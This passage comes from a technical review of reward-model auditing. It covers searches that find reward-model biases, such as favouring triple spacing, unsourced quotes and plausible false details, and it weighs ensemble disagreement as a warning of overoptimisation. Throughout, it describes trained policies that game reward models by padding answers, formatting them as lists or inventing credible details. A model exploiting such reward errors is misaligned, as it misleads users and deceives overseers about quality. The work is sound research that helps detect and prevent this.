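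Another language model then reads several answers to one prompt, with their scores, and lists features that correlate with the scores. Its instructions don't mention reward models, because it might otherwise repeat biases described in its training data. The program also reverses the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers look like the worst. This makes the task look like describing faults, which steers the language model towards undesirable features.

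About 64 candidates enter an evolutionary search. In each round, the program makes counterfactual pairs for every candidate on 16 or 32 prompts. It discards up to 40% of the candidates because they lower the reward model's score and up to 30% because the judge rates them favourably. Because of these caps, a candidate that lowers the score can still survive. Of the rest, the program keeps the 16 that best combine a high bias strength with a low judge preference. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the next round tests the survivors and their variations together. After five rounds, ten candidates remain.

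Wang and colleagues test these candidates more strictly on new prompts, using all three rewriters and correcting for how many candidates there are. They then remove duplicates by hand, along with anything a person wouldn't find undesirable.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Seventeen candidate attributes from 7 of the 20 topics reached a final test on unseen prompts. Ten passed, meaning the reward model significantly favoured the attribute and the judge significantly disfavoured it. These attributes include claims that the assistant learns continuously from its conversations, praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, and, when someone asks for help with wrongdoing, a description of the mistakes that get people caught.

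The strangest bias is a preference for three spaces between words instead of one. On questions about politics, tripling the spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the result only 2% of the time. Few people would have thought to test for this bias, and the search reached it by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed "contains spelling errors". Spelling errors lowered the score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. But "extra spacing between words" raised the score, and triple spacing followed from that.

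The preference also depends heavily on the topic. It was strongest on conspiracy theories, at +2.4, and reversed on requests to draft a workplace email, at −3.7. The average was positive on 13 topics and negative on 7. Similarly, turning text into a list made no difference on a broad mixture of prompts but added 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides.

Another result bears directly on invented trials. On questions about plausible but fictitious events, the search found that the reward model favours responses containing a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote and tested their own attribute, the inclusion of specific false details subtle enough to seem credible. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited response in only 16% of pairs. The description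 "quotes an official" was therefore accurate but too narrow.

Some of the other bias strengths may be inflated. In two of the three printed examples for one bias, the original answer is little more than "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence suggesting a mental health professional. The rewriter was told to keep the length roughly the same, but adding a sentence to such a short refusal makes it much longer. Some of the gain could come from a preference for any answer that says more than a bare refusal.

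### How well the search works

Wang and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with a flat best-of-N search, which proposes all its candidates at the start and keeps the best. They tested 320 candidates per topic in every version and scored each version by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, giving less weight to biases that resembled one another. Five rounds with four variations per survivor scored highest, followed by three rounds with eight variations per survivor, then the flat search.

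This evidence is fairly thin, since they ran each version once and only six topics produced biases to compare. They say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The extra rounds may also help simply because a candidate that survives several of them has held its place on fresh prompts each time. The flat search picks its winners from a single batch of 32 prompts, so it will include more candidates that scored well by chance.

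To estimate what the method misses, the researchers planted biases they could verify, using three attributes that a program can detect (openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists). The same model served as both the reward model and the judge. For responses with the planted attribute, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted an equal amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores. The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It seems to list noticeable features whether or not they explain the scores, so the later tests have to determine which ones do.

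The attribute's frequency in the sampled answers mattered more. The language model did best when only some of the answers had the attribute, and the model can't propose a feature that none of the answers has. These tests used only ten trials per setting and covered only the proposal step, so the recall of the whole search remains unknown.

This blind spot may be less serious for forecasting, because early in training a policy will seldom produce features that never appear in the samples, and so will seldom be rewarded for them. This holds only if the samples resemble the policy's own answers, and here they came from six other models.

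### Explaining one choice at a time

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make the proposals more accurate. Their explainer is a language model that is given two responses, is told which one the reward model scored higher, and lists behaviours that might account for the difference. The researchers then test each proposed behaviour in two ways. Adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. They train the explainer further to favour proposals that pass both tests.

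Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of the behaviours that GPT-4o proposed without special training passed both tests, compared with 38% to 48% of those proposed by the trained explainers. More than half of the trained explainers' proposals therefore failed, although most of them presumably sounded reasonable. Without the second test, which removes a behaviour instead of adding it, He and colleagues would have accepted 53% to 65% of the trained explainers' proposals.

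A behaviour that passes isn't necessarily a bias, since a reward model should respond to accuracy and clarity. The next step is to pick out the behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, so the result depends on who picks them.

### Fixed tests for known biases

Many auditors skip the search and test for a fixed list of named biases. This takes less work, and the results are comparable because every reward model gets the same tests. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, which the table lists as Skywork-Llama-8B. The older DeBERTa model is from 2023.

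| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34 points | −9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −12 | −31 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −14 | −23 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25 | −23 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −8 | −27 | 31% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. For the padding test, a language model lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. DeBERTa's accuracy then rose sharply, as the usual account of length bias predicts. Accuracy fell for the four newer models, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's dropped from 81% to 56%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.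 A forecaster who predicted from general knowledge that a policy would learn to pad its solutions would have been wrong about the direction of the bias in four of the five models.

Even this result doesn't carry over to all prompts. On a mixed benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose somewhat with length (rank correlation 0.27). Longer answers may have been better there, a possibility that counterfactual pairs are meant to rule out.

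To test how the reward models score hedging, the auditors put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this phrase to correct answers lowered their scores enough that accuracy fell by 23 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the reward models generally gave the confident one a higher score. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score less than 1% of the time. A policy trained against such a model would gain little reward by expressing doubt.

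The last column covers only questions on which the reward model chose the right answer when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward model switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. The rates ranged from 24% to 43% even among the three Skywork models, which were trained with the same procedure but started from different language models.

Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected scores. The newer models tended to score a correct answer higher when it was listed first, while DeBERTa tended to score it higher when it was listed last. They also tested whether each reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This matters for forecasting because the policy is also a language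 model with its own style. But these correlations are weaker evidence of bias than counterfactual pairs, because text that resembles a strong model's may also be better.

An auditor with access to the reward model's activations can also use the same pairs to help repair a bias. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference in final-layer activations between, for example, hedged and direct answers, and removed that direction before computing the score. This considerably reduced the length and hedging biases, but it did not work for agreement with the user. On mathematics questions, the edit made AllenAI-Llama-8B agree with wrong suggestions more often (89% instead of 76%). Where the model had been wrong and the user was right, its agreement with the user fell from 96% to 28%. A repair that looks successful on the audit pairs may also fail under optimisation, and a proof discussed under "How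 forecasts have fared against trained policies" shows that audit scores can't certify a repair.

### Comparing the reward model with people

Fein and colleagues decided in advance what an unbiased reward model should prefer. That works for mathematics but not for style, where people may like the attribute being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 100 pairs for each of five attributes (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), and collected three judgements per pair.

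They report two figures, skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the response with more of the attribute, and they compare it with the same share for people. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can match people's skew and still disagree with them often. For example, if people choose the flattering response in 50 pairs out of 100, the reward model could choose it in only the other 50, so that the two disagree on all 100.

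A reward model's preference for an attribute has to be compared with people's preference before it can be called a bias. The reward models preferred the response formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often. The reward models did worse on vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration was above 50%. Across the five attributes, reward models and other language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases.

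The training data showed these preferences only faintly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54% of the time. When only one response had a list, they chose it 66% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Someone forecasting from the preference data alone would have underestimated how strongly the reward model relied on some of these attributes.

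The four reward models in this study had a sycophancy skew slightly below the human one. This seems to conflict with the high rates in the table above, but the two audits tested different behaviors. Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery to answers about matters of opinion, while Fein and colleagues tested agreement with a factual mistake. A forecast that used only the word "sycophantic" would be too vague to check, because the word describes both behaviors.

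### Thirteen patterns in matched pairs

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of audit to professional work. Its test set, *RewardHackBench*, contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns. Of these pairs, 419 come from an existing benchmark. For the other 784, two attorneys prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as a fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat, and law students reviewed the results. These flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length can't explain a preference for them.

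Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on 967 held-out pairs. Overall, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but accuracy varied widely between patterns. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored the answer that kept its caveats higher only 21% of the time. When the bad answer leaned on fake or unsupported authority, the closest pattern here to an invented trial, it scored the good response higher in 55% of pairs. InternLM2-reward did so in 90% of these pairs with 1.8 billion parameters and 84% with 20 billion, so a larger model is evidently not always more accurate. Some of these figures rest on about 70 pairs and could be off by 10 points either way.

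One reward model, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, appears in both this audit and the one by Fein and colleagues. It had the largest penalty for hedging in their tests, but on the legal questions it gave the higher score to the answer with its caveats intact 71% of the time. It apparently penalises "I'm not entirely sure" much more than it penalises legal caveats. Saying that it "penalises uncertainty" would fairly summarise the audit by Fein and colleagues but would be misleading about the legal questions, so a forecast should stay close to the wording and the prompts that the auditor tested.

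### From the size of a bias to a forecast

An audit can measure how large a bias is on the audit distribution, but not how likely a policy is to exploit it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether policies learn the biases they measured. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn some of the biases in their study, because the starting policy would be very unlikely to write text that exploits them. Fixed probes can also miss a bias that training later exposes.

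Skywork-V2-8B's biases toward triple spacing and unsourced quotations had nearly the same strength, about 1.2 points, each on its own topic. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a 1.2-point lead multiplies the odds of a response by exp(12), or about 163,000. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers. If the starting policy wrote them at that rate, nearly every answer would contain one after training.

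None of the sampled answers had triple spaces. If the starting policy produced them once in 10,000 answers, the same formula would give them a share of 94%. If it produced them once in a billion, their share would be about 0.02%. Finding none in a few hundred samples is consistent with both rates, and measuring the bias strength more precisely wouldn't help determine which is right.

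## Disagreement among reward models as a warning

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If the members give a response very different scores, some of them must be wrong about it, and the forecaster learns this without knowing the right score. This method therefore seems to need neither a judge to confirm that a high-scoring response is bad, as adversarial search does, nor someone to name the attribute, as a bias probe does.

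The usual argument for treating disagreement as a warning is that the reward models in an ensemble are trained on much the same comparisons, so they should agree about responses that resemble those comparisons. Where they disagree, the data did not determine the score, and each model generalized differently. A policy trained against one model could then learn to produce responses which that model overrates.

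### Building an ensemble

In the ensembles that take the least compute, the members share almost all their parameters. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained one reward model on part of a set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze its network, added nine more heads, and trained all ten. Each head produces its own score from the same features.

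Other researchers fine-tune each member separately. Coste and colleagues varied the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the new head and the order of the training data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data. For each member, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, resampled the data too, but trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed pretrained model.

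In all these ensembles, the members start from a single pretrained language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models, some of which started from language models pretrained with different seeds. Repeating pretraining takes far more compute, because it is the most compute-intensive stage of training. A developer can avoid repeating it by combining models that different companies have already pretrained, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) does with models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

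The choice of reward models affects how much disagreement a forecaster will see. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less than pairs that shared one. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model therefore tends to understate how uncertain the scores are.

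### Computing disagreement on one response

For k members with scores r₁ to rₖ and average r̄, the variance is

(1/k) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²,

and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the disagreement in points of reward. Some researchers divide by k − 1 instead, which makes the result slightly larger. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the herbal tea question.

| | Cautious answer | Answer with an invented trial | Garbled answer |
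|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Member 2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Member 3 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Member 4 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Member 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| Average | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.02 | 0.97 | 2.10 |
| Standard deviation of the lead over the cautious answer | – | 0.06 | 1.68 |

The members' raw scores for the invented trial differ by almost a point, mostly because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero and member 2 scores everything higher than member 3 does. Subtracting each member's score for the cautious answer removes these offsets. All five members then score the invented trial about 1 point above the cautious answer, with almost no disagreement, while their scores for the garbled answer still vary widely.

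Bukharin and colleagues rescale every reward model's scores, which removes offsets too. Gleave and Irving convert each lead to a preference probability and take the variance of the probabilities. This works for comparing ordinary responses, but it makes disagreement about very high scores look small. Leads of 5 and 8 points become probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%, although a policy would gain a lot by increasing its lead from 5 points to 8.

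A small ensemble also measures disagreement imprecisely. If the members' scores for a response follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from two members is typically off by about 75%. With five members the error is about 36%, and with 42 it is about 11%.

### Why a policy might favour disputed responses

The formula for the optimal policy gives the hypothesis a more exact form. Suppose a member's score is true quality plus an independent error, and that among responses of one kind the error is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β). The errors of the responses that the trained policy produces then average

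s²/β

instead of zero. With β = 0.25, the policy's score overstates quality by 0.16 points if s is 0.2, and by 1 point if s is 0.5. Optimisation thus overshoots more where the errors vary more, even though the member has no average bias towards either kind of response.

The policy will also produce more of the second kind. If the two kinds have the same average score and the same spread of true quality, the errors multiply their shares by exp(s²/(2β²)), which is 1.4 for the first and 7.4 for the second. The formula assumes that the starting policy can produce enough different responses for some to have large errors, which is reasonable for long texts.

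Disagreement is useful here only as an estimate of s, and it estimates only the part of the error that differs between members. It also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. The spread can be high when the member used to train the policy scores a response far too low, and a policy would avoid that response.

### How much scores change when the model is retrained

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much ten identically configured reward models differed when scoring responses from four parts of RewardBench, a public benchmark. In every part, the models' scores for the preferred response had a median variance of at least 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied considerably, so offsets can't fully explain the disagreement. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), which seems to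 describe the same experiment, adds that the models' relative preferences were much more consistent on reasoning prompts.

These figures are weaker evidence about retraining than they appear. The main text describes the ten reward models as independently trained, but according to an appendix they are ten heads on one frozen network. If that network's features don't distinguish real trials from invented ones, none of the heads can either. Full retraining could change the features, and therefore the scores, in ways this experiment can't show.

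Some of the variance may also come from the heads' random initial weights. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the optimiser that Banerjee and colleagues used, this moves each weight by about 0.02 at most, which is roughly the size of the random values such a layer usually starts with. The heads could then disagree about a response because training ended before they converged, rather than because the preference data didn't determine its score.

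The experiment doesn't test whether the disputed scores were wrong. Banerjee and colleagues used the variances in training by multiplying the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores. In 80 runs with GPT-2 as the policy, this cut the share that ended up worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5%. But if the policy's responses had variances of around 4, as on the benchmark, the method also made the penalty about four times as strong overall. A uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced that share just as much, without using which responses were disputed.

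### Testing whether disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving ran two tests on comparisons of summaries, most of them summaries of Reddit posts. The first test was of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons for people to label. If disagreement shows where a reward model needs more training data, labels for disputed comparisons should improve it faster than labels for random ones. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. Over five runs with a 417-million-parameter model, this method did not significantly outperform random choice.

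Such a failure doesn't prove that disagreement is uninformative, because all the comparisons might have been about equally useful to label. The second test therefore measured errors directly. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its preference probabilities as correct, much as later experiments use a gold reward. They then trained an ensemble on labels sampled from this model for a subset of the comparisons, and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble's probabilities were furthest from the first model's.

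Spearman's coefficient was 0.25 with 3 members and reached 0.36 with 42. Suppose a forecaster picks the 100 most disputed of 1,000 comparisons. At a coefficient of 0.36, if the two rankings are related as they would be for normally distributed quantities, about 25 of these will be among the 100 largest errors, compared with 10 for a random choice. The forecaster will miss the other 75 or so large errors.

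Part of the improvement with ensemble size probably comes from measuring the spread more precisely. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough for a reliable estimate. But they suspect the underlying problem is that all the members started from one pretrained model and stayed similar to it. They note that selecting by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks in an earlier study of simulated robots and Atari games, which did not involve pretrained language models. The later result on pretraining seeds in *Helping or Herding?* fits this explanation, although it concerns agreement between reward models, not their errors.

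This evidence is from 2022 and covers one task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The test also counted errors in either direction, but only overrated responses are exploits. The summaries came from an existing dataset, so no policy had optimised them to score well. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports a negative result for selecting by disagreement and cites Gleave and Irving's result as a precedent.

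### Ordinary and adversarial responses

Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in random seed, and measured how the disagreement between them correlated with the gold score. On ordinary samples from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. On responses from the policy they had trained to attack one of the reward models, the correlation was −0.70, and the responses with the most disagreement usually had the lowest gold scores.

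One reason for the difference is that the attack produced much higher levels of disagreement, and any relationship is easier to detect over a wide range. This is probably not the whole reason, because a single straight-line relationship with constant scatter would give both correlations only if disagreement varied about 20 times as widely among the adversarial responses as among the ordinary ones. More likely, small disagreements are mostly noise, and only large ones indicate a bad response.

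The second correlation is also partly due to the attacker's reward, which is higher when the second model's score is lower. Average scores from the model under attack were similar in the two sets, so a large disagreement among the adversarial responses mostly means that the second model scored the response low. The correlation of −0.70 shows that the gold model usually scored such responses low too, but disagreement may be less informative about responses that an ordinary policy learns to write.

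The result also calls for caution because Bukharin and colleagues used one pair of reward models and don't report how many responses they measured. Two models give a very imprecise estimate of spread, which would weaken any correlation on ordinary samples. The definition of disagreement is also slightly unclear. They first define it as the standard deviation of the scores, but just before reporting the correlations they reuse the symbol for the attacker's objective. That objective would be little more than the second model's score with its sign reversed, so it should correlate clearly with quality even on ordinary samples if the second model is any good. The correlation of −0.05 therefore suggests that they used the standard deviation.

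### What this means before training

Disagreement among reward models is weakest as a warning when a forecaster has only ordinary samples. Suppose the forecaster flags the 2.5% of the starting policy's responses with the most disagreement. If quality falls linearly with disagreement, a correlation of −0.05 means the flagged responses are on average only about 0.12 standard deviations worse than the rest. With a correlation of −0.70, the 2.5% of adversarial responses with the most disagreement would be on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean for that set.

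Disagreement is therefore more useful for checking responses that a search has already found. Bukharin and colleagues kept an adversarial response only if the reward models' disagreement about it was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. Without this filter, the share of attacks that passed their strict test on training prompts fell from 93% to 73%. But only responses the search finds can be checked this way, and a policy trained in the ordinary way seldom produced responses as bad as the attacker's.

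Best-of-N is a middle option, because it shifts the samples towards high scores without training a policy. A forecaster could draw several hundred answers to each prompt, keep the one that member 1 scores highest, and see how the other members score it. If the chosen answers beat the average answer by 2 points on member 1's scores but by only 1.2 points on the others', about 0.8 points of the lead probably come from errors specific to member 1. Comparing this drop between medical questions and arithmetic would forecast where member 1 will most overrate a policy trained against it. However, the comparison wouldn't identify the exploit, and it covers only responses that the starting policy already produces fairly often.

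### Disagreement while the policy trains

If policies move towards disputed responses, disagreement about their responses should grow during training. Coste and colleagues found that when PPO maximised the average score of an ensemble of five reward models, the variance between the models' scores almost tripled. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. Penalising this variance in the reward held its growth to about 20% and reduced overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* also reports that disagreement tends to increase during training, as the policy adapts to the particular reward model it is trained on.

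These results support the hypothesis, but they come from responses that exist only once training has begun. A developer could stop a run when disagreement rises. To show that disagreement can forecast exploitation, an experiment would have to measure it for several kinds of response before training, then check which kinds the policy learned to overuse. Flipped labels also raise an ensemble's variance from the start, so no single variance threshold can work for every ensemble.

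Sahoo and colleagues relate disagreement to the amount of damage. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each version used a different β, which sets how closely DPO holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The gold measure was the share of correct final answers.

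| β in the first stage | Average disagreement | Accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Damage here is the area under the gap between the reward models' score and true accuracy, each divided by its starting value, counting only periods when the gap is positive. Disagreement and damage rise together across the three settings, and Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a more cautious first stage leaves the policy more prone to exploit the reward models in the second. But with only three settings, two unrelated quantities would fall into the same order one time in six. From the second setting to the third, damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%, so a forecaster could hardly have inferred the size of the damage from the disagreement. Sahoo and colleagues don't report repeated runs, although their proposed benchmark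 protocol asks for at least three seeds.

The damage measure may be unreliable. The gap was negative for most of training, and in the run with the lowest β it fell to about −3 million. The definition would produce a number of this size if no answer in the first batch was correct, because it would then divide later accuracy by a number close to zero. A run that started this way would almost never have a positive gap, and its measured damage would be low whatever the policy learned. The low figure for β = 0.31 could therefore be due to chance in the first batch. The correlation between disagreement and the gap over each run would be the most direct evidence, but Sahoo and colleagues describe it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

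## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble reflects only the errors that differ between them. If every model overrates invented trials by the same amount, disagreement doesn't reveal the error. *Helping or Herding?* trained policies against ensembles and found several habits that came from such shared errors.

The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences. For news, the reward models estimated whether the summary followed from the article. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

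Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, best-of-N picked a Reddit summary that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% using an ensemble whose members didn't. A larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data judged these comparisons. PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on those preferences, also served as a judge and detected more cases in which reinforcement learning made the answers worse. The larger reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors, which would have hidden part of the damage.

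The researchers then describe five habits that set the trained policies apart from both the starting policy and the preference data. About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five habits appeared even when the reward was the average of five members with different pretraining seeds. Policies trained separately against three of the five members wrote about as many lists as the policy trained against the average, so an error can apparently survive averaging even if it is weaker in some members.

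### What averaging keeps and what disagreement measures

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* sets out the algebra behind this result. Once the members' scores are on a common scale, member j's score for response y to prompt x has three parts:

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y).

Here q is true quality. The offset bⱼ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't change which response scores highest. The error eⱼ varies between responses and averages to zero across them.

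Now suppose that each error is the sum of a part c(x, y), which all members share, and a part uⱼ(x, y), which belongs to member j alone. Write b̄ and ū for averages over the members. Then

error of the average score = b̄ + c + ū
member j's distance from the average score = (bⱼ − b̄) + (uⱼ − ū).

The average score ū contains all of the shared error c, but subtracting ū from a member's score cancels c. Disagreement is computed from these differences, so it does not depend on c. Averaging does reduce the member-specific errors, because they partly cancel.

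To see how much, suppose that every member's error has variance σ², that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, and that the offsets have been removed. For an ensemble of k members,

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k
expected disagreement = σ² × (k − 1)(1 − ρ) / k,

with disagreement measured as a variance. The two quantities always add up to σ². With four members and ρ = 0.5, the average score's error has a variance of 0.625σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.375σ². With ρ = 0.9 the figures are 0.925σ² and 0.075σ². Of two ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement therefore has the less reliable average.

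A convenient summary is the effective size of the ensemble,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is the number of members with unrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate. Four members with ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 1.6. Adding more members of the same kind can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

### Why the scores alone can't reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no statistic, including disagreement, can expose an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares, unless the forecaster brings in further assumptions or outside information.

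Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Imagine a second world in which the true quality of each response is q + h and every member's error is eⱼ − h. In that world, member j's score is

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = rⱼ.

Every member gives every response the same score in both worlds, so any statistic computed from the scores, including the average, the disagreement and the correlations between members, is also the same. But the shared error differs between the worlds by h. Since h could have been any such function, the scores are compatible with any shared error.

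In the earlier example, five reward models scored an answer with an invented trial about 1 point above a cautious answer, with almost no disagreement. The answer with the invented trial may be 1 point better, or it may be 2 points worse, with every member overrating it by 3. More members, more prompts or better statistics won't show which is true. Comparing scores across members on the responses one member scores highest has the same limit, because it can only estimate how much more that member overrates those responses than the others do.

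The usual solution is an anchor, a measure of quality that doesn't come from the ensemble, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. But if the anchor's score is q + η, where q is the true quality and η is random noise, then each member's measured error is eⱼ − η. Because the same noise appears in every member's measured error, it looks like a shared error. In a simulation with four members, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, anchor noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimated variance of the average score's error from about 0.62 to 1.63. Using two anchors with unrelated noise solves this problem, because the noise doesn't contribute to the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. In the same simulation, this method gave an estimate of 0.62 at every noise level.

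Faulty anchors have misled researchers about which errors models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions on which all 37 language models in a comparison were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which looked like the clearest evidence of a shared error. In six of those seven cases, the answer key used as the anchor was wrong or more than one option was correct.

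An anchor that shares the ensemble's error hides it, as the larger reward model probably did in *Helping or Herding?*. Two anchors with unrelated errors are also hard to find. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared reward models based on Llama and Mistral as anchors and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of anchor could therefore decide which responses appear overrated on open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists.

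### How far a search can exploit the average

The variance formula describes typical responses, but best-of-N tends to pick one with a large error. Write v for the variance of the average score's error, and let M be the largest of the errors on N sampled responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then for any λ > 0,

exp(λ × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ N × exp(λ²v/2),

where E denotes an average over repeated samples. The left-hand step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The right-hand step holds because exp(λM) is at most the sum of N terms, one for each response, and each term averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

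E[M] ≤ (log N)/λ + λv/2,

and the value of λ that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into √(2v log N). The chosen response's error can't exceed M, so apart from any average offset, best-of-N overstates quality by at most √(2v log N) on average. By a similar argument, the chosen response is on average at most twice that amount worse than the best response in the sample.

The table gives the limit on overstatement, in points, when each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 point.

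| Reward | N = 16 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Average of four, ρ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Average of unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Increasing the ensemble from one reward model to four lowers the limit by about a fifth, and adding any number of further models lowers it by only about another tenth. A larger search can cancel this gain, since even an infinitely large ensemble has a higher limit at N = 1,000 than a single reward model has at N = 16.

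These are upper limits, and the actual values can be much lower. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limits don't apply to heavy-tailed errors, which a token search may uncover, or to ordinary policy training, which can move the policy towards responses whose errors are larger and no longer average zero.

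### Effective size measured on reward models

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also reports measurements on public reward models. One ensemble of four combined two models based on DeBERTa, a small older language model, with one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. Its effective size was 1.56 on responses from one small policy and 1.49 on responses from another. The anchor was a separate reward model based on Llama. Random noise in the anchor would make the effective size look smaller than it is, while errors the anchor shares with the ensemble would make it look larger, so the true figure could be above or below 1.5.

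With best-of-32, using these four reward models instead of one DeBERTa model reduced the overstatement of quality by 33% for one policy and 46% for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best available response fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can evidently reduce this overstatement without choosing much better responses. But the comparison used only one set of four models, so part of the change may be due to the particular models in that set.

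A more careful audit tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. A policy with 360 million parameters generated 32 solutions to each problem. When the scores of all five reward models were averaged, the top-scoring solution was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems. For another 27%, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct, but a wrong one scored highest. The full ensemble's share of correct choices was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single reward model's, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Five other ways of using the scores, including taking the lowest one or weighting the models by their error covariance, were not clearly better than averaging.

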